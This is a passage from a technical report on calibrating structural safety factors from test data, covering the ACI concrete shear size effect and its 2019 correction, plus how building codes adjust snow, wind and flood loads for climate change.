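This equation is the previous section's β formula solved for φ. To reach a given β, average strength must exceed average load by the factor exp(β√…), where the square root contains all the scatter. Average strength is Rn times the averages Mm, Fm and Pm. For a member that just passes the check, φRn equals the factored load, and Cφ is the factored load divided by the average load. Combining these relations gives the equation. For the previous section's steel beam, Cφ was 1.48, average strength was 1.07 times nominal and β was 2.49, and the equation gives its φ of 0.90.

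The addition is CP, which enlarges the measured scatter when there are few tests:

CP = (1 + 1/n)·m/(m − 2)

Here n is the number of tests and m is n − 1. The term 1/n allows for error in an average taken from only a few tests, and m/(m − 2) allows for error in the estimate of their scatter. The second term is the variance of Student's t distribution, which statisticians use in place of the normal curve when they estimate scatter from a small sample. With three tests, m is 2 and the expression would divide by zero, so the specification substitutes 5.7.

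Suppose a formula for a new product is right on average and its test ratios have a V of 0.15. For structural members in bending or compression, the specification sets Mm at 1.10, VM at 0.10, Fm at 1.00 and VF at 0.05. It uses a β of 2.5, and its Cφ of 1.52 and VQ of 0.21 correspond to a live load five times the dead load. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a stricter β of 3 and equal dead and live loads, for which Cφ is 1.37 and VQ is 0.13.

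| Number of tests | CP | φ with the specification's values | φ with β of 3 and equal loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

With the specification's values, a manufacturer who goes from four tests to ten can use over a fifth more of the product's strength, even if the new results look just like the old ones. Going from ten to a hundred adds only about 4%. After a dozen or so tests, further testing hardly helps, and to gain much more the manufacturer has to reduce the scatter by finding a better formula.

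The specification also sets a minimum of 0.065 for VP. Three studs cut from the same coil of steel may agree to within 1% by luck. Without the minimum, a VP of 0.01 from three tests would give a φ of 0.92, higher than the 0.83 that a hundred tests with normal scatter produce. With the minimum, φ is 0.82. For a manufacturer with a hundred equally consistent tests, the minimum would lower φ by only about 0.02, so it mostly affects those with small samples that have unusually little scatter.

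Other rules guard against misleading results from small samples. When a manufacturer relies on tests alone, the specification requires at least three identical specimens, and more if any result differs from the average by over 15%. Testers must give a reason for dropping any result. They must scale the results down if the steel in the specimens was stronger than specified, but may not scale them up if the steel was weaker. When the tests are meant to confirm a calculation method, measured and predicted strengths must correlate at 0.80 or higher, and engineers may not use the method beyond the sizes and materials tested.

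New Zealand's guidance on metal roofing uses a simpler penalty. *Allowance for variability of materials* requires the design strength to be below the lowest test result divided by a factor from a table, *Variability Factors*. The factor falls from 2.21 with one test to 1.49 with ten for a product whose strength has a V of 20%, but only from 1.20 to 1.10 for a V of 5%.

Both methods correct for sampling error, assuming that the tested specimens resemble the ones builders will install. A hundred tests from one laboratory on one batch of steel would bring CP close to 1 but provide little evidence about other batches.

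### The European procedure and computer analysis

In Europe the corresponding procedure is in Annex D of EN 1990, the Eurocode on the basis of design. The analyst plots measured against predicted strengths and fits a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the bias. The analyst then divides each measured strength by its prediction corrected for bias. The spread in the logarithms of these ratios gives the formula's scatter, which is combined with the scatter in materials and dimensions to get one V for strength. With plenty of tests, the design strength is set 3.04 standard deviations below the average, the product of the target β (3.8) and the fixed sensitivity factor α (0.8). With few tests, it is set further below. *Analysis of partial safety factor method based on reliability analysis* (Salehi, 2019) applies the procedure to tests of masonry shear walls and derives one factor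 for model error and another for the wall's resistance as a whole.

If strength is lognormal, the partial factor follows from a short formula:

γ = 1 / (μ·exp(−α·β·V))

Here μ is the average strength divided by the strength that the code formula gives. Nadolski and Sykora applied this formula to a steel beam in bending, with model error fixed at a bias of 1.00 and a V of 0.05, and got factors from 0.97 to 1.21. The spread came entirely from the steel, because mills differ in how far their products exceed the specified grade and in how consistent those products are. They recommend a factor of 1.1.

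The fixed α makes this procedure less accurate. Slobbe and colleagues calculated α for each of their slabs and found that the standard values were badly wrong for most of them, particularly where two varying loads acted together.

Engineers can also replace the code formula with a nonlinear computer analysis, which divides a structure into many small elements and calculates how they behave as the concrete cracks and the steel yields. Such a model should be more accurate than a one-line formula, but its results depend on the person running it, who chooses the size of the elements and supplies material properties that a simple formula does not need. In *Assessment of Model Uncertainties in the Analysis of Reinforced Concrete Structures*, Sýkora, Červenka and Holický count these choices as part of the model error. They report that in competitions to predict shear strength, measured strength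 averaged about 1.15 times the prediction, with a V that ranged from 0.05 to 0.3 and reached 0.6 in exceptional cases.

Both the Eurocode for concrete bridges and the fib Model Code apply a separate factor for this error to the result of a nonlinear analysis. The Eurocode recommends 1.06, which Sýkora and colleagues consider too low in most cases. As a very rough estimate, they give computer models a bias of 1 and a V of 0.2, which yields a factor of 1.28 in the short formula above. They use a reduced α of 0.32 because a separate factor already covers the material, and the material and the model error are unlikely to be at their worst together.

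Even 1.28 may be too low for some kinds of failure. The reduced α is based on the assumption that model error is a minor part of the uncertainty in strength. Slobbe and colleagues found that model error made up nearly all of the uncertainty for shear in slabs, at least with the code formulas. If the same is true of a computer model with a V of 0.2, α should be close to 0.8 and the factor close to 1.8.

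### What a more accurate formula gains

Thin steel columns show how much a formula's accuracy affects its φ. Their flat sides can ripple under load long before the whole column gives way. The traditional American method allows for this by treating part of each flat side as missing. The newer Direct Strength Method uses a computer to find the load at which the whole cross-section would buckle, then calculates the column's strength from that load. The American Iron and Steel Institute's *LRFD and LSD Resistance Factors for Cold-Formed Steel Compression Members* (2010), based on work by Karthik Ganesan and Cristopher Moen at Virginia Tech, compares the two methods on 675 column tests.

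The comparison covered only columns without holes, because the new method did not yet cover holes. Excluding angle sections and columns outside each method's permitted dimensions left about 390. The new method had almost the same bias as the old one (1.05 against 1.04), but a lower V (0.14 against 0.17) and a higher φ (0.87 against 0.83). For columns in which rippling reduces the strength, φ was 0.89 against 0.81. For the rest, the two methods use the same equations and gave nearly equal results.

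But a higher φ does not always mean a better formula. For columns with a hat-shaped cross-section, φ was 1.13 for the new method and 1.21 for the old one, even though the new method had less bias and less scatter. Both values are above 1 because both methods underestimate the strength of these columns. Dividing φ by the bias gives a fairer comparison, the share of the average measured strength that a designer may use. For hat sections, that share is 91% with the new method and 90% with the old. For columns that ripple, it is 86% with the new method and 81% with the old.

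Columns with angle (L-shaped) sections show how much scatter lowers φ. The measured strengths of the 75 angle columns averaged 2.76 times the old method's predictions, and one column held almost ten times its predicted load. Yet φ for the group was only 0.62, because V was 0.76. Most of that scatter was a trend rather than random error, since the method's underestimate grew steadily with slenderness. For the 38 less slender columns, the bias was 1.35, V was 0.26 and φ was 0.93, so treating the trend as scatter made their factor a third lower than it needed to be. Splitting a database this way is legitimate when there is a physical reason for it, as there is here, but an analyst who tries enough splits will find a high φ somewhere by chance.

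Codes are slow to give designers the benefit of more accurate formulas. The American specification adopted a φ of 0.85 for these columns in 1991, based on 264 tests. In 1996 it adopted more accurate equations for slender columns but left φ at 0.85. Nadolski and Sykora complain more generally that improvements to formulas are "barely reflected in partial factors". In this case the larger collection of tests supported the old value, since it also gave 0.85 for the traditional method. Committees that want to reward accuracy also have to accept cuts in φ. For the Direct Strength Method, Ganesan and Moen recommended 0.90 for columns that ripple and 0.95 for those whose cross-section distorts, but they also recommended lowering φ to 0.80 for columns that do neither, which they called "slightly unsavory".

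The new European concrete code, EN 1992-1-1:2023, lets designers use lower factors when they know more about a structure than the standard values assume. Slobbe and colleagues describe the draft of Annex A as detailed guidance on adjusting the factors for materials. Earlier guidance from fib, which Sýkora and colleagues cite, gives 1.05 as the usual factor for errors in dimensions but allows 1.0 if an engineer measures an existing structure and finds hardly any deviation.

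Knowing a structure's material strength and dimensions more precisely helps little when most of the uncertainty comes from the formula. For a slab in shear under the Eurocode 2 formula, knowing the concrete strength and the dimensions exactly would lower the safety factor by only about 2%. The formula's own error would remain, and only breaking the slab would show whether the formula overestimates or underestimates its strength.

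### How much depends on the database

These factors are only as reliable as the collections of tests behind them, and different collections can give different error estimates for the same formula. Sýkora and colleagues list three earlier estimates of the error of the Eurocode 2 shear formula, which the table compares with the 2022 estimate. The last column shows the result of applying the short European formula to each estimate, with an α of 0.8 and a β of 3.8, as if model error were the only uncertainty in strength.

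| Tests in the database | Bias | V | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 718 (published 2005) | 1.75 | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| 193 (published 2004) | 1.02 | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 184 (published 2007) | 0.94 | 0.13 | 1.58 |
| 744 (Slobbe and colleagues) | 1.14 | 0.24 | 1.81 |

The factors differ by more than a fifth. The first and third almost agree, but only by coincidence, since the formula is very conservative with large scatter by one estimate, and slightly unsafe with fairly small scatter by the other. Sýkora and colleagues note that the bias of 1.75 is a discrepancy that still needs explaining. The 184 tests of 2007 covered only beams loaded fairly far from their supports, which may partly explain their low scatter. For the Model Code formula, other studies found values of V between 0.11 and 0.19, and Slobbe and colleagues attribute such differences to the choice of database and distribution.

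Some of the published values do not come from tests. In the same list, the V of 0.05 for concrete columns in compression comes from a working draft, whose writers had checked that it was consistent with the factors already in the Eurocodes. Using it to justify those factors would therefore be circular.

Slobbe and colleagues call every study of this kind, including their own, "somewhat arbitrary" until the profession agrees on which distributions to use. Agreement would make results comparable, but it would not fill the gaps in the test data. Most of the specimens in their database are less than half a metre deep, because large ones are expensive to build and hard to break. The researchers believe that the database contains too few large members and too few with little steel. The shortage of large members matters particularly in shear, where the strength per unit of area falls as a member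 gets deeper. Unrepresentative tests distort the fitted distribution and, through it, the factor. The small-sample correction cannot fix this, because it adjusts only for having few tests, and 744 is plenty.

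## What happened when a shear formula was used beyond its tests

The shortage of large specimens has misled engineers before. In 1963 the American Concrete Institute (ACI), which publishes the US concrete code, ACI 318, adopted a shear formula based on laboratory beams that averaged about 13 inches in depth. Engineers then used it for slabs and foundations many times deeper. This was a covariate shift, as described earlier for learned models, because these members were outside the range that researchers had tested. ACI corrected the formula in 2019.

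### The warehouse collapses and the 1963 formula

On 17 August 1955, about 4,000 square feet of roof fell under its own weight alone at the Wilkins Air Force Depot in Ohio. According to UNC Charlotte, concrete frames ran 400 feet across the warehouse in six spans, and the designers had relied on the concrete alone to resist shear. No stirrups (vertical steel bars that hold a beam together when a sloping crack opens) crossed the plane where the girder broke. Severe cracks had appeared two weeks earlier, and the roof fell even though workers had propped the girder. A year later, a roof also fell at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia, where the frames followed a revised design with a few stirrups.

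Both designs met the codes of the day. The usual explanation for the collapses is that the concrete had shrunk and the expansion joints had locked, which put the frames in tension as well as shear. That explanation does not involve depth. Warehouses built to the same plans survived where the joints worked. Researchers at the Portland Cement Association later reproduced the failure by loading beams in bending and tension together. Anderson (1957), in *Rigid Frame Failures*, wrote that the way concrete members transfer shear was "not fully understood".

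ACI then revised its shear rules, drawing on ten years of research and a large collection of tests. Aguilar, Popok and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Evaluation of ACI 318 Strength Reduction Factor for One-Way Shear*, give the simpler version of the formula that was still in the 2014 code:

Vc = 2·√f′c·b·d

Vc is the shear force in pounds that the concrete can carry, f′c is its specified compressive strength in pounds per square inch (psi), and b is the member's width. The effective depth d is the distance from the compressed face to the centre of the steel bars on the other side. Dividing Vc by b·d gives the shear stress at failure, which is 2√f′c at any depth, or about 126 psi for 4,000-psi concrete. By this formula, a slab twice as deep should therefore carry twice the shear.

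### Why deep members fail at lower stress

The fall in shear strength per unit of area mentioned earlier is called the size effect. According to *Large Scale Experimental Tests of Size Effect in Pile Caps* (Laughery, Ichinose and colleagues, 2025), researchers have known of it since at least the 1970s. They still disagree about its cause.

One explanation, developed at the University of Toronto, is based on the width of cracks. Bending opens vertical cracks in a beam. Stones project from the rough faces of each crack and interlock, so the crack can still transmit shear, but it transmits less as it widens. In the theory that Frank Vecchio and Michael Collins published in 1986, the most it can transmit is

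v = 0.18·√f′c / (0.31 + 24w/(a + 16))

where w is the crack width and a is the size of the largest stones, both in millimetres, and stresses are in MPa. For concrete with a strength of 43 MPa and 14 mm stones, a crack 0.2 mm wide can transmit 2.5 MPa and one 3.3 mm wide only 0.4 MPa. Halfway up a deep slab, cracks are further apart than in a shallow one. If the steel stretches by the same proportion and the cracks are twice as far apart, each must open about twice as wide. The deeper slab therefore loses its interlock at a lower stress.

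The other explanation, from Zdeněk Bažant at Northwestern University, is based on energy. Concrete under a stress σ stores elastic energy in proportion to σ². As a crack advances, it releases the energy stored in a band of concrete beside it. This must supply the fracture energy, the fixed amount needed to create each unit area of new crack surface. The zone of fine cracking at the crack's tip sets part of the band's width, and the rest grows in proportion to the beam's depth d. The crack therefore grows when σ²(1 + d/d₀) reaches a fixed value, where d₀ is the depth at which the two parts of the band are equal. The failure stress is then proportional to 1/√(1 + d/d₀), so it changes little with depth in shallow beams but roughly halves each time the depth of a very deep beam quadruples.

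The two theories predict similar strengths at most tested depths. In one version of the Toronto theory, for concrete with one-inch stones and a constant strain in the steel, strength is proportional to 50/(38 + 0.75d), where d is the depth in inches. As depth increases from 10 to 40 inches, predicted strength falls to 67% of its starting value, compared with 63% in Bažant's formula with d₀ set at 10 inches. At 160 inches, the predictions are 29% and 34% of the 10-inch value. Even there, the gap is smaller than the usual scatter in shear tests, so a few large specimens are not enough to tell which theory is better.

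### The four-metre slab strip

Collins, his colleague Evan Bentz and their student Phil Quach tested a much deeper member in Toronto in 2015, as the University of Toronto's *Shear brilliance* recounts. Their specimen represented a strip 25 centimetres wide cut from a slab 4 metres thick. It spanned 19 metres and weighed 48 tonnes. Builders use slabs this thick. The Wilshire Grand Center, a 73-storey tower in Los Angeles, stands on a foundation 5.4 metres thick, though its designers allowed for the size effect.

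A hydraulic jack pressed down on the strip, which had stirrups on only one side of the jack. The side without stirrups failed at a load of 685 kilonewtons (kN). The 2014 ACI code predicted failure at 2,615 kN, 3.8 times the actual load. The Canadian code, which uses the Toronto theory, predicted 675 kN. The ratio of 3.8 exaggerates the ACI formula's error because the strip's own weight used up some of its strength before the jack applied any load. With the shear from that weight included, the formula's prediction was too high by a factor of 2.6.

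A companion beam 300 mm deep, made from the same concrete, failed at about 2.8 times the shear stress of the large strip. Both were part of a series of Toronto tests on members without stirrups. Some of these tests appear below, and the ratios there compare total shear forces, as in the earlier table of invented beams.

| Effective depth (inches) | Measured ÷ 2014 ACI code | Measured ÷ Canadian code |
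|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 18 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| 36 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| 55 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| 74 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 151 | 0.38 | 1.01 |

An engineer who tested only the shallowest of these beams would have called the ACI formula conservative. Deep members also give less warning before they fail. The 4-metre strip had sagged by about 1/2000 of its span when it failed, far less than the 1/360 allowed in normal use for the steel beam in this report's first section.

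The side with stirrups carried 2,161 kN, partly because the jack was closer to its support. Its measured strength was within 4% of the 2014 code's figure. Stirrups keep cracks closely spaced and therefore narrow, which largely removes the size effect. The danger was in thick slabs and foundations, where engineers traditionally leave out stirrups because installing them slows construction.

### The prediction contests

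Before the Toronto test, the researchers invited academics and practising engineers to predict the failure load. *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics*, by Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues, reports that the 66 entries ranged from 250 to 3,773 kN. Half were between 1.5 and 5.5 times the measured load. Cervenka and colleagues won overall with a prediction of 745 kN, an error of 9%. Their computer model combined the two theories, using fracture energy to model how the cracks opened and the Toronto formula to limit the shear across them.

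After the contest, the winners checked how much their prediction depended on their modelling choices. Changing only the size of the model's elements gave predicted loads between 646 and 906 kN. Letting the concrete's tensile strength and fracture energy vary randomly from place to place gave loads between 544 and 907 kN. The method therefore could not reliably produce predictions as accurate as the winning entry.

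The University of California, Berkeley, held a similar contest in 2021 for a beam 3.56 metres deep. It drew 59 entries, and the winner, Lawrence Burkett, predicted the failure load of the side without stirrups to within 2.7%. He used a program by Bentz that analyses one cross-section at a time and does not use fracture energy. *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test* (Xu, Dönmez and colleagues, 2023), a response from Bažant's group, calls such contests "in essence, a lottery".

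Xu and colleagues base their argument on how little the contestants knew about the concrete. The organisers gave the contestants its specified compressive strength, but not its tensile strength or fracture energy, which can differ widely between concretes of the same compressive strength. Xu's team ran their own computer model with three plausible concretes that all matched the measured compressive strength. The predicted failure loads were 511, 673 and 884 kN, which are 3%, 36% and 79% too high. The team chose the first concrete after seeing the test result and accept that its close fit does not validate their model.

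They also used the scatter of earlier tests to estimate the chance of coming within 2.7%. Their estimates ran from 0.14% to 8.46% depending on the method, and they considered 0.90% the most realistic. If each of the 59 entrants had an independent 0.90% chance, the chance that at least one would come that close would be about 41%. A near-perfect winning entry is therefore weak evidence for the winner's method.

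Two other claims by Xu and colleagues go too far. They say that cross-section analysis without fracture mechanics won both contests, but the overall winners in Toronto used fracture mechanics. They also conclude that nothing can be learned from a single test about whether a design code is correct. That is true when two methods differ by less than the ordinary scatter, which in their data has a V of about 0.22 for very deep beams. But the Toronto strip had only 38% of the strength calculated from the 2014 code, far too large a gap for that scatter to explain. Xu and colleagues also accept that a formula's trend with size should match tests of different sizes in the same concrete, which the Toronto strip and its small companion provide.

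### The 2019 correction

ACI 318-19 multiplies the shear strength of members without the minimum stirrups by a size factor:

λs = √(2/(1 + d/10)), but no more than 1

Here d is in inches. The size factor is Bažant's formula with d₀ set at 10 inches, scaled so that the reduction begins at that depth. *Development of One-Way Shear Design Provisions of ACI 318-19 for Reinforced Concrete* (Kuchma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes how the new rule was developed. The rule also accounts for the amount of lengthwise steel, replacing the 2 in the old formula with 8·ρ^(1/3), where ρ is the area of that steel divided by b·d. When ρ is about 1.6%, this term equals 2, so the old and new formulas differ only by the size factor. The table shows the nominal strength per foot of width for a slab of 4,000-psi concrete with that much steel.

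| Effective depth (inches) | λs | Old formula (kips) | New formula (kips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 15 | 15 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 61 | 38 |
| 160 | 0.34 | 243 | 83 |

Making the slab 16 times deeper now multiplies its calculated strength by only about 5.5. Between the depths of the two Toronto specimens, the size factor λs falls by a factor of 2.8, the same as the measured drop in stress. The full rule gives a failure load of 394 kN for the large strip, well below the measured 685 kN, partly because the strip had little lengthwise steel.

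### Why adoption took 35 years

Bažant and his student J.-K. Kim proposed the correction to ACI in 1984. Northwestern University's *After a 35-Year Push, Bažant’s Size Effect Law Adopted* attributes the delay to education, since few civil engineers study fracture mechanics before doctoral level. That account comes from Bažant's side, and ACI had other reasons to hesitate.

Ramirez (2005), in *ACI 318 Structural Concrete Building Code*, searched the test database for beams that had failed below their calculated strength. The code's other requirements would have prevented engineers from building most of these beams without stirrups. On that evidence, the formula looked safe where the code allowed its use, but Ramirez also found very few tests of members deeper than 36 inches. Even now, only about 4% of shear tests involve an effective depth of more than a metre.

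Supporters of a correction also disagreed about its form. Bažant's group was still comparing rival formulas for an ACI committee in 2015 (Yu, Le and colleagues, *Comparison of Main Models for Size Effect on Shear Strength*). There was also no run of collapses to force a decision, and Aguilar and colleagues note that engineers had not reported problems with the shear design of beams. That record is weak evidence of safety, because very deep members without stirrups are uncommon and few ever carry their full design load.

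### Objections and the 2025 revision

The new rule gained legal force through the 2021 International Building Code, according to S. K. Ghosh Associates' *An Overview of Changes from ACI 318-14 to ACI 318-19*. Manufacturers of precast concrete, who cast slabs and vaults in a factory, soon objected. Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update*, by a former director of the manufacturers' trade association, reports that calculated shear strength fell by about 30 to 40%. Thicker slabs would require expensive new moulds, and buried slabs no more than 12 inches thick had performed well for decades.

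The article attributes the reduction to the size factor, λs, but that factor is at least 0.95 for a slab no more than 12 inches thick, so most of the reduction must come from the new steel term. That term alone lowers the calculated strength of a slab with 0.4% steel by 37%. The manufacturers' good record is relevant to the steel term because it comes from the kind of slab they still make, but it provides no evidence about slabs several feet thick.

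Many of their engineers switched to the US bridge code. According to the article, that code has no size factor, but its shear rules are based on the Toronto theory, which accounts for size through the spacing of cracks.

ACI changed the rules again in 2025. In *Code Update*, Taylor and Zeisler, the committee's chair and secretary, describe a new lower limit on the concrete's share of shear strength, which they say brings the equations closer to the test data. ACI also went back to the 2014 equations for cantilever retaining walls, basement walls, pile caps on closely spaced piles, and shallow foundations that can be treated as rigid. Taylor and Zeisler do not explain these exemptions. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reports a government agency's complaint that the 2019 rules caused problems for its existing basement and retaining wall designs.

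The exemption for retaining walls is questionable. The 2014 equations were least safe for deep members without stirrups, and Aguilar and colleagues give large, thick retaining walls as an example of such members. The exemption is justified if these walls carry shear better than the slabs and beams in the database, but the difficulty of revising existing designs is not evidence that they do.

### Why a lower φ could not replace the size factor

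Aguilar and colleagues used 784 tests of members without stirrups to check whether the resistance factor for shear, φ = 0.75, still suited the new formula. They calculated the model error separately for three ranges of depth.

| Effective depth | 2014 formula: bias | 2014 formula: V | 2019 formula: bias | 2019 formula: V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 inches | 1.71 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| 10 to 33 inches | 1.35 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 0.18 |
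| Over 33 inches | 0.58 | 0.22 | 1.38 | 0.23 |

Earlier calibrations had assumed a bias of 1.16 and a V of 0.11 at every depth, based on expert opinion. Even with measured values, analysts could have missed the problem if they had pooled all the tests. Aguilar and colleagues cite a pooled bias of 1.51 and a V of 0.38 for the 2014 formula, from Kuchma and colleagues. If dead and live loads are equal and variation in materials and dimensions is ignored, the earlier formula for β gives about 2.5 for the pooled figures, close to the value for an ordinary steel beam. Under the same assumptions, it gives 0.2 for members over 33 inches deep, so more than two in five would fail. In their fuller analysis, Aguilar and colleagues find a β between 0 and 1 for slabs with an effective depth of 45 inches designed to the 2014 code.

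When a formula leaves out a variable that affects strength, no single safety factor can be both economical for ordinary members and safe for extreme ones. If ACI had kept the old formula and lowered φ instead, φ would have had to fall from 0.75 to about 0.32 to give the deepest group the same average margin as the middle one. Thin slabs would then have had to be 2.3 times as strong as before, even though the formula already underestimated their strength. A φ of 0.32 would still have been too high for the deepest foundations, because the formula's error keeps growing with depth.

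When the formula includes depth, the bias is nearly the same in all three groups, and one factor can be used for most members. Aguilar and colleagues found that φ could rise to 0.80 for members up to 33 inches deep and for those with stirrups. They targeted a β of 3.0, taken from past practice that had proved satisfactory, but would have preferred 4.0 because shear failures are sudden.

Deeper members without stirrups still fall short of a β of 3.0. They would need a φ of 0.60 or less to reach it, because V in that group is still 0.23, partly because few such members have been tested. Northwestern University predicted in its announcement that the new code would bring the failure probability of very large structures close to one in a million. A β below 3.0 means a calculated failure probability above 1 in 740. Such figures are notional, but they don't support that prediction. The size factor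 removed the error that grew with depth, and reducing the remaining scatter will take more tests of large members or a better formula.

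## How codes handle hazards that change over time

Concrete fails in shear the same way now as it did in 1963, so ACI could correct its formula and expect the correction to last. Estimates of wind, snow and flood loads are less dependable because they come from past records, and the climate may change while the building stands.

### From a weather record to a design load

To set a snow load, an analyst takes the heaviest load on the ground in each winter on record and fits an extreme-value distribution, a curve designed for the largest value in a period. A common choice is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that a year's maximum stays below x is

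F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − u)/a))

Here u is the most likely yearly maximum and a sets the spread. Suppose the maxima from 40 winters average 1.0 kilopascal (kPa), roughly the weight of 100 kg on each square metre, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then a is 0.31 and u is 0.82. Setting F(x) to 0.98 gives 2.04 kPa, a load that any one winter has a 2% chance of exceeding. Engineers call this the 50-year load because winters that exceed it are 50 years apart on average, an interval known as the return period.

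The same curve puts the 1,000-year load at 2.97 kPa, although 40 winters of data provide little direct evidence about so rare a load. Codes either multiply a fairly common load by a load factor or use a rarer load with a factor of 1.0. In this example the 1,000-year load is 1.46 times the 50-year load, so a factor of 1.5 on the 50-year load gives nearly the same result.

A building that stands for 50 years has a 64% chance of meeting its 50-year load at least once, because the chance of avoiding it every year is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. This calculation assumes stationarity, meaning that future years follow the same distribution as the years on record.

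Now suppose the yearly chance rises steadily from 2% in the first year to 4% in the fiftieth. Multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding the load gives a 22% chance of avoiding it in all 50 years, so the chance of meeting it at least once is 78%. The table repeats the calculation for rarer loads whose yearly chance also doubles over the 50 years.

| Return period at the start | Chance in 50 years, stable climate | Chance in 50 years, yearly chance doubles |
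|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 64% | 78% |
| 100 years | 39% | 53% |
| 500 years | 9.5% | 14% |
| 1,000 years | 4.9% | 7.2% |

A small increase in load is enough to double these chances. In the snow example, adding 0.22 kPa (11% of the 50-year load) to every winter's maximum would do so. A trend of 0.22 kPa over 50 years would also be hard to detect, because with 40 winters of data it would be smaller than the standard error of the estimated trend.

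More than 50 engineers, climate scientists and officials from 14 countries met in Copenhagen in June 2025 to discuss this problem. Their statement, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), concludes that structures built now will "most likely" fall short of today's safety requirements near the end of their lives, 50 to 150 years from now. Code committees can redraw load maps from newer records or add a margin for the change they expect. Neither step makes existing buildings safer, and engineers have to reassess those one at a time.

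### Redrawing the map

A new map reflects past change, but it is still based on the assumption that the future will repeat the record. For ASCE 7-22, the 2022 edition of the US load standard, ASCE used more recent data and set new ground snow loads to reach a target reliability. The new loads are 12% higher on average and much higher in some places, according to *Engineering Tips* (2026), a newsletter from the metal-building manufacturer Nucor Building Systems. California's home builders asked the state to study the new loads further, but the California Building Standards Commission (2025) proposed to adopt them unchanged.

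Maps can also be wrong about the present climate. In *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes*, Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023) divided the loads calculated from weather-station data by the loads on national maps. For Germany, this ratio averaged 0.71 for snow, with a coefficient of variation (V) of 0.17, and 0.83 for wind pressure, with a V of 0.27. Both maps therefore overstate the load on average, but if the ratios are lognormal, as the study assumes, the wind map is too low at about one site in five and the snow map at about one in sixty.

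Formichi and colleagues then searched for the partial factors that bring a mix of steel, concrete, timber and masonry members closest to the Eurocode's target β of 3.8. They did this once assuming the maps were exact, once applying the average bias everywhere, and once letting the bias vary from place to place.

| Load | Factor in the Eurocode | Maps exact | Same bias everywhere | Bias varies by place |
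|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Snow | 1.50 | 2.52 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| Wind | 1.50 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| People and furniture | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

The snow and wind factors are well above the Eurocode's 1.50, partly because the search also cut the factor for permanent loads to 1.10. With that factor kept at 1.35, a single factor for all variable loads comes out at 1.52 when the bias varies by place and 1.57 when the maps are exact. Under the existing factors, average β is 3.90 with varying bias and 3.82 without any bias. Some cases are weaker than these averages suggest. Steel members reach only 3.77 even with varying bias, and the study gave snow only a tenth of the weight, so the averages mostly reflect other loads. Many other combinations of factors do almost as well as the best one, so the figures in the table are less exact than they look.

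The caution in the maps is an example of the hidden safety described earlier. If Germany redrew its snow map to match the measurements and kept the factor of 1.50, design snow loads would fall by 29% on average. If it also raised the factor from 1.96 to 2.52, loads would fall by only about 9%, with the same average reliability. Designers would gain that 9% because the new map would be equally accurate everywhere.

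### Adding a margin for expected change

The US flood rules now include such a margin. Until 2023, ASCE 7 used the 100-year flood and applied a load factor of 2.0 on coasts exposed to waves. *Major Changes to ASCE 7-22 Flood Loads* (Coulbourne, Cox and Mandrick, 2024) explains that this doubled the force of the water without raising its level. The factor made no difference to a house just outside the 100-year flood area, because its flood load was zero. In 2018, Hurricane Michael severely damaged two recently built houses just outside that area.

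ASCE's second supplement to the 2022 edition, published in May 2023, requires ordinary buildings to withstand the 500-year flood and more critical buildings to withstand the 750-year or 1,000-year flood (National Institute of Building Sciences, 2023). ASCE cut the load factor to 1.0 because the rarer flood now provides the margin. It also lowered the assumed water speed after an Army Corps of Engineers study confirmed that the old formula was very conservative. The committee checked the combined effect of these changes against the standard's reliability targets.

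Designers of coastal structures must also add 50 years of sea-level rise to the flood depth. The minimum assumes that the sea keeps rising at its historical rate, so they must add at least 200 mm where it has been rising by 4 mm a year. This minimum doesn't depend on a climate model, but it will be too low if the rise speeds up. Designers may use the Army Corps' higher projections instead.

The US wind maps still make no allowance for climate change. They rely on historical data, according to the structural engineers' association NCSEA in *Do the ASCE 7 wind speed maps include the effects of climate change*. A new chapter on loads in future conditions is planned for the 2028 edition of ASCE 7, according to NIST's *Resilient Infrastructure and Future Hazard Impacts*. NCSEA describes the chapter as guidance for designers, owners and local authorities who wish to design for future conditions,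 so it may not bind anyone else. *Forward-Looking Codes and Standards*, a workshop report by Obeysekera, Goupil and colleagues that NIST published in August 2026, still lists converting climate projections into design criteria as a research need.

Canada's 2025 model building code, released that December, is the first national building code to include climate projections, according to *New 2025 National Building Code uses future climate data for first time* (Jafarpur and Smith, 2026). The projections assume global warming of 2.5 °C above the 1986–2016 average, or about 3.3 °C above the late nineteenth century. The code uses the projected value for a design condition if warming makes it more severe, and keeps the historical value if warming makes it milder.

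*Introducing Future Building Design Values*, a guide on the Canadian government's climate data site, ClimateData.ca, gives the example of North Vancouver, where the 50-year ground snow load is projected to fall from 3.0 kPa now to 0.9 kPa by the end of the century. With rain and a reduction for roofs included, the roof load falls from 1.95 to 0.7 kPa. The guide still recommends designing a roof built today for the historical value of 1.95 kPa, because the roof has to survive this decade's winters.

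The Canadian code also now defines wind loads by 500-year values and snow loads by 1,000-year values, with load factors of 1.0, according to Canadian Contractor's *Sunday Big Read* (2026). The home builders' association found that some snow loads for houses had risen by more than 44% since the 2020 code, and CHBA's *NMCC on Climatic Data* says committee members are drafting a correction. Moving from a 50-year to a 1,000-year load raised the value by 46% in the earlier example, so the new definition may explain much of this increase. Provinces are due to adopt the code by mid-2027 and can make local changes.

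The new Eurocode for snow loads, published in 2025, includes a climate-change factor whose value each country chooses. *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025), from the European Commission's research centre, the JRC, uses a factor of 1.0 in a worked example, which leaves the load unchanged. The Copenhagen group plans to propose Eurocode amendments, or advice for national annexes, within four years.

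### The dispute over uncertain projections

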